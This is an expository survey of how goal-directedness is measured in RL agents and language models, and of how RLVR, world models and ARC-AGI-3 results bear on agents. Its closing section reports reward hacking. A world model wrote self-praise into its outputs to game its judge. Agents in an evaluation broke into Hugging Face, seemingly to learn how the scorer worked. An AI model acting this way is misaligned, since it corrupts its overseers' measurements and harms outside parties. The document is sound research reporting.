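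Ward and colleagues apply their causal test of intention, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. Here they guarantee the coin by placing it directly in front of the agent. The agent from varied training then stops heading for the end of the level, so it did intend to get the coin. The standard agent still heads for the end, which suggests that it didn't intend to get the coin. Strictly, this second result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself, since the researchers couldn't check every combination of outcomes.

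Like the robot that went to the lit room, the standard agent might instead want the coin but believe that coins are always on the right. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, provide evidence against this. They tested ways for a CoinRun agent to decide when to ask a supervisor for help, and found that when the decision was based on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all, in which case the agent could hardly have a false belief about where coins are.

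"Go right" is also only a guess at the goal. The coin was always next to a wall, so the agent could have been looking for the wall. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured "go right" as an account of the policy, but the agent's critic, which estimates values, had learned a different proxy based on location. Two components of one agent can therefore fit different goals.

Other experiments tested whether agents had learned different proxies for the rewarded goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The agents trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then were tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests. They routinely collected all the keys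 before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

These failures count as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is still pursuing some goal and hasn't just stopped working. Langosco and colleagues define this by comparing how probable the agent's behaviour is under two mixtures, one of agents with various rewards and the other of arbitrary policies. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent get a low reward in the new environment and that its behaviour be more probable under the mixture of agents. This definition gives a yes-or-no answer, but goal-directedness can also be a matter of degree.

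MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into such a measure. They ask how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. The prediction must not assume perfect competence. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. In an MDP these are the soft-optimal policies π_β, where β is 1 divided by the temperature. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, uses whichever of them predicts best:

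MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the average E is over the agent's actual behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or right, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives this move a probability of 80% and has an average log-probability of −0.50, while a random guess scores −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. If it always went to the cheese, it would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, since β can be negative, so MEG measures how strongly behaviour depends on the cheese but not whether the mouse wants it.

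Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. An agent that can't affect the value of a utility function always scores 0 for it. If the observer doesn't know the utility function, an algorithm can search for the one with the highest score, using a neural network to represent the candidates.

The researchers tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent tries to reach a goal with a reward of 10 while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff with a reward of -10. As they made the policy more random, the MEG score for the true reward fell from 2.4 when 10% of actions were random to 0.20 at 50% and almost zero at 90%. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and measured the best policy's score for each goal size.

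| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, so the score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal grows. The search still finds high scores because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based search gives only a lower bound because it may miss the best utility function. This happened in the first row, where the search scored lower than the true reward.

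MEG also depends on which variables the observer considers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it takes, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's first absurd explanation. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over outcomes instead of actions. The score also covers only the situations the agent encounters. On CoinRun's training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end predict nearly the same actions, so MEG could hardly distinguish the two goals.

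### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A weak agent may try hard and still fail, and MEG would give it a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead compare a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

GD = (R − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R is the model's average score on a task, R_random is the score of random actions, and R_able is the predicted score if the model used its abilities fully. Suppose random actions build towers averaging 15 cm, the model is predicted to average 17 cm if it uses its abilities fully, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

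To estimate R_able, the researchers break each task into parts and test them separately. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by about 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 is off by only about 0.2 cm. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate a block's height. The researchers apply its errors from that test to the blocks in the tower task to simulate which two blocks a model with that measuring ability would choose.

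Three other tasks involve dividing blocks into two towers of similar height. In the first, the model is given the heights and only has to name the best arrangement. In the second, it must also build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. In the third, it must also measure the heights itself. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

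No model appeared fully goal-directed on the two tasks that involved measuring, although the shortfall could be due to chance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was one part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor arrangement anyway. The length of the conversation didn't explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made the problem worse.

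The measure separates effort from ability. No model performed perfectly on the task with interruptions, but the two most goal-directed models did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers in isolation but no better than the others on the full task, so it scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and in most cases the order was similar when the researchers measured how persistently models rebuilt a tower that kept falling.

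However, a low score has more than one explanation. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, and a model that pursues brevity as well as tall towers would take fewer measurements. Everitt and colleagues measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, and all eight models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the method remains more useful than the scores.

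### Looking for beliefs and plans

An agent can also fail because it has an inaccurate representation of its situation, so Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activations. In February 2026 they reported on how GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, moved towards a goal square in grids it received in full as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of size and density, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

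The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

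They then trained probes to predict what each square contained from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time. The decoded maps placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. After the model had reasoned, the maps' accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, perhaps because its activations now represented its next move more than the layout.

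The researchers used these maps to check whether mistaken moves made sense on the grid the model seemed to represent. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. This suggests that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, though, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid. The decoded maps also explained the model's moves less well overall, since 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the decoded maps, compared with about 87% on the real grids.

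The researchers used another probe to try to decode the next ten moves at once. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Its accuracy on the first five moves together was higher before reasoning, at 7.3%. Random guessing would give 0.1%, but that is a low bar because the moves in a route aren't independent. The researchers also edited the activations to move the represented goal or agent. This changed the model's choices only when they edited every layer at once, and editing single layers at the positions they had probed had no effect. Probes may therefore be able to read the maps and plans in places where the model doesn't use them.

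### Whether the goal is in the agent or the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or something to stop its hunger, and the goal a measurement finds depends on which candidates the observer considers. On their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They add that most formal models leave out other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, each must predict what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

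Rajcic and Søgaard raise a different problem for methods that look inside a network, which is that networks can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tested whether classifiers could identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents, without first defining goals or searching for them.

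MacDermott and colleagues agree that MEG measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and that a low score doesn't prove the absence of a goal. But once the observer has chosen the variables, how well a goal predicts the mouse's movements is a matter of fact. Dennett likewise distinguished choosing a stance from finding that it works. One of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples is that if there is no cheese, every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards it. But MEG gives all of these behaviours a score of 0, which is right if none of them provides any evidence of that goal.

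The experiment with 1,000 networks shows that a goal can be hard to read from raw weights. The weights may still contain that information, because someone could probably identify each network's task by running it on a few examples. Arghal and colleagues had more success with activations, but they decoded beliefs and plans, and the goal was already in the prompt, so their results don't show that a probe could find a goal nobody had specified.

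Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. Experiments can also partly solve the problem of choosing between similar goals, since they can separate any two goals that predict different actions. The maze with the yellow gem and the red line separated colour from shape, which had always appeared together in training. But the observer has to think of both goals first, and the CoinRun agent's behaviour on its training levels gave no reason to suspect that it was ignoring the coin.

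## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Language models such as GPT-OSS-20B usually learn in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The result is a probabilistic model, since multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text. Reinforcement learning then trains the same network as a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes when the answer is complete.

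Some texts record an agent's actions and its environment's responses, such as a log of commands typed into a computer and their output. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that predicting such records trains a policy and a world model together. The probability of a record, like that of a history in an MDP, is a product of terms for actions, which form a policy, and terms for observations, which form a world model. This policy imitates whoever produced the records, including their mistakes, but reinforcement learning shifts it towards actions that earn reward.

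### Reweighting the pretrained model

If training maximises reward and nothing else, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward, because any probability on the second-best text lowers the average. To prevent it, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model π₀:

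J(π) = E[r(x)] − β D(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a complete text, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) over texts drawn from π. It is 0 when the two models are identical and large when π often produces texts that are very improbable under π₀. The coefficient β sets how much reward a given departure must earn. The policy with the highest J is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

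where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(x) and substitute the result into J. The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose a correct answer to a question earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The table shows how often the best policy answers correctly for two pretrained models.

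| β | Pretrained model right 10% of the time | Pretrained model right once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | Almost 100% | 99.8% |

If the pretrained model gives an answer a probability of 0, that probability stays 0 whatever the value of β. The penalty preserves variety by keeping the relative probabilities of correct answers the same, so a correct solution that was four times as likely as another stays four times as likely.

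The formula is the same as in planning as inference, with β as the temperature and the pretrained model in place of random actions. Korbak and colleagues therefore interpret the training as a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for adjusting language models, because it causes collapse without the penalty and because some methods that minimise a divergence but are not reinforcement learning work well. They concede that their account is little help in choosing β.

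The formula also assumes that the model writes the whole text. If a website or a tool supplies part of it, the reweighting must apply only to the model's own choices, as in the repaired version of planning as inference.

### Rewards from automatic checks

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. For mathematics and programming, a simple program can often check the answer instead. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

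The best-known published case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company started from a pretrained model and trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without first showing it worked solutions. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed a set of tests, and another for marking off its reasoning in the required format, regardless of the reasoning's content.

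For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm, GRPO, compared each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO uses these advantages in a policy gradient, with the group average as the baseline, so it needs no critic. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the comparison provides no training signal. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%.

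DeepSeek-R1-Zero's success rate on single attempts at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer throughout training, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried alternatives. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the team first trained on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly lowered performance.

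The team set β to only 0.001. Taken literally, the formula would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, although this is a rough comparison because GRPO rescales rewards. The team also replaced π₀ with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model could keep drifting from its starting point. The penalty can therefore hardly explain why this training worked. This weakens Korbak and colleagues' case against the reinforcement learning framework, at least where a program can check the answers.

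### New abilities or more reliable ones

A higher success rate on single attempts could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. To separate the two, researchers allow many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

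When p is 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is 92%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. The table shows their results on competition mathematics for a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained the model with GRPO, without a KL penalty.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
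|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training quadrupled the model's single-attempt success rate on the training problems, but reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, in programming and in problems that include pictures. Given enough attempts, the original model solved 23 of 30 AIME problems, while the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found that most weren't lucky guesses. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's reasoning, raised the success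 rate however many attempts the model had.

Some of the paper's own figures are less clear-cut. All six training algorithms in one comparison scored slightly above the original model at 256 attempts on MATH500, an easier set of problems. In the table, most of the loss on new problems came after step 150, when single-attempt success on those problems had almost stopped rising. That looks more like the result of training too long on the same problems than a fixed limit of reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty (β = 0.001), single-attempt success was similar but success at 128 attempts was much lower. The reweighting formula suggests that a penalty should protect variety, but the formula describes the best policy, which actual training may not reach.

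*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the crossover as polarisation. If training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 10% to 90% but lowers it on another from 2% to 0%, average success on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. The average chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, however, falls from nearly 100% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds such losses on problems that the original model rarely solves. Training samples a limited number of answers to each problem, so the model may settle on a common wrong approach before it produces a rare correct one. With eight answers and a 1% success rate, all eight are wrong 92% of the time.

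The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that RLVR also makes some previously unsolved problems solvable, and that the total number solved hides these gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Part of this gain could be luck, because a model with a 0.2% success rate fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the result of a second experiment, in which updates restricted to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on two difficult benchmarks. Updates on problems with more successes could lower it.

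An earlier reply, ProRL, reported that much longer training kept the trained model ahead at every number of attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (October 2026) gives a theorem that would reconcile this result with the crossover. When the number of attempts, k, is very large, the easier problems are all solved and the comparison depends on the hardest ones. The original model must eventually overtake the trained one if training lowers success on a sufficiently wide range of those hardest problems, and otherwise there is no crossover.

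How much a model gains from RLVR also depends on its ability before training. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), models with 3 billion parameters failed at formal causal reasoning both before and after RLVR, while those with at least 7 billion improved on several kinds of question. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports a consensus that RLVR mostly improves how a model selects among possible answers to problems it could already solve, and may unlock new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

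I think the distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one matters less for agents than the dispute suggests. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole task succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the task succeeds 82% of the time. The original model could do every step, but in practice it couldn't do the task. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file also can't make 256 attempts and keep the best one. The crossover matters most where many attempts are practical and a program can recognise a correct one, as in the search for a mathematical proof.

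### Predicting the replies of an environment

An agent learning long tasks by reinforcement learning needs an environment to practise in, but real websites and computers are slow, and mistakes on them are sometimes hard to undo. A language model could replace them if its world model were good enough. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five text environments. ALFWorld simulates household chores, SciWorld simulates school science experiments, TextWorld is a text adventure, WebShop is an online shop, and StableToolBench simulates software tools. The model was given the history and the agent's latest action and had to predict the environment's reply word for word.

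| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, after training on the environment |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% |

A small model trained on records of the environment was far more accurate than a much stronger one given only a few examples. The TextWorld scores understate accuracy, since different wordings can describe the same situation.

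Accurate single predictions can still produce a useless plan, so Li and colleagues also let seven language-model agents complete whole tasks inside the trained model. They then repeated the agents' actions in the real environment and compared the success rate with that of agents working there from the start.

| Environment | Acting in the real environment | Repeating actions chosen inside the model | Ratio |
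|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The shop was hardest because the model had to invent search results. When the researchers started it from real search results, the ratio for agents based on GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The world model was trained on GPT-4o's behaviour and was less reliable for agents that behaved differently. In a version trained on fewer SciWorld records, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. Replacing some of GPT-4o's records with those of three other agents raised it to 0.81 but lowered the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.87 to 0.75. Such a model may be accurate only in situations its training data cover, like the taxi models whose navigation failed after a detour.

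An imperfect model can still prevent mistakes. In WebShop a purchase ends the task, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase first and buy only if the model predicted success. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 33.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. With up to 50 checks, Claude's gain shrank to one percentage point. A long series of checks changes the text the agent responds to, and may lead the agent into situations that the model predicts badly.

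*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, extends the approach to seven kinds of environment, including web search, software development and Android phones. The team trained two models on more than 10 million recorded interactions, first by plain prediction, then on examples of reasoning about the next state, and finally by reinforcement learning. On a benchmark that the team designed, another language model compared each predicted reply with the real one. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. Every model did worst on web search, where the best score was 37.8.

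The more informative experiments used the world model to train other agents. The team generated 4,000 simulated tasks for OpenClaw, an agent platform absent from the world model's training, and trained an agent on them. The agent's score on one benchmark of such tasks rose from 47.9 to 55.0. When an ordinary Qwen model simulated the environment instead, the score was 47.8, so the gain depended on the quality of the simulation.

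For web search, the team built fictional worlds with invented facts, so that an agent couldn't answer from memory. Training in these worlds raised an agent's score on real searches from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. The team deliberately left complete answers out of the simulated search results, and the agent learned to open more pages, whereas the one trained with the live engine learned to open fewer. This shows the value of controlling the environment, but a real search engine with shortened results might also have taught the agent to open more pages.

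The team also trained an agent to predict replies, without using any tools. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. When its reasoning included a prediction of what an action would do, the prediction was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. In one task, configuring a mail server, the trained agent correctly predicted that its first idea would fail and changed its plan before acting. Better prediction is a plausible reason for the higher score, but the team compared the trained agent with the same agent before this training, and practice at another kind of reasoning might also have raised the score.

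### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Most of these tests give the agent a description of its task, but ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, does not. The agent plays abstract, turn-based games and must explore by acting, build a model of the rules, work out what counts as winning, and plan a way to get there. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was 0.50%, according to the revised figures in the April version of its paper, *ARC-AGI-3*.

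In September, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. A harness is the program that passes each observation to the model and carries out the action it chooses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it decides to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and automatically condenses long histories.

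| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With the standard harness, the agent's notes have to serve as its belief state, so it loses whatever it doesn't write down. OpenAI had already seen this effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it kept its reasoning.

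TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Astra's score came from an adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the adapter gives a better idea of what the complete system can do. It lets the model keep its memory between moves, as human players do.

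At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. It wrote compact notes on where objects were and how they interacted, and used them to plan sequences of moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it did model-based planning with a model it wrote itself during the game. It wrote a program to solve a maze game, extended it to cover fights and moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened.

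ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games are deterministic and have definite endings, so a player, unlike the parcel robot, never has to weigh uncertain outcomes against each other. The scores also measure the whole system, so they can't show how much of its ability came from reinforcement learning.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits a flaw in its reward, as the corridor robot did by stepping back and forth for bonuses. Training a language model against another model's judgement makes this easy. While training Qwen-AgentWorld, the Qwen team found that the model had begun to include praise for its own output in its predictions. A simulated reply might include the claim that the operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The model also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both behaviours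 raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

The team responded by basing a tenth of the reward on fixed programs that praise can't influence. It also told the judge to require an exact match when only one reply could be correct, and hid the model's reasoning from the judge. DeepSeek's researchers had run into the same problem. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks. The last stage of training had 1,700 steps, and they used rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400 because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

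The reweighting formula shows how much a KL penalty can limit this. Suppose a self-praising reply is a thousand times less likely than an honest one under the pretrained model, but its reward is higher by 1. With β at 0.2, the best policy still gives the honest reply about seven times as often as the self-praising one. With β at 0.1, it gives the self-praising reply 22 times as often as the honest one. A penalty therefore discourages tricks that are rare under the pretrained model more than common ones, and one as small as DeepSeek's would discourage hardly any.

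Automatic checks have flaws too, and an agent with access to a computer may be able to look for them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

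OpenAI later drew on the incident to build a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in none, but the comparison is fair only if Astra also ran without such safeguards. The test also covers only one form of reward hacking. A model can stay within its authorised target and still write code that passes the tests without doing the job. A result of zero also doesn't rule out a low rate of violations. A model that went beyond its target 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 100 independent trials.
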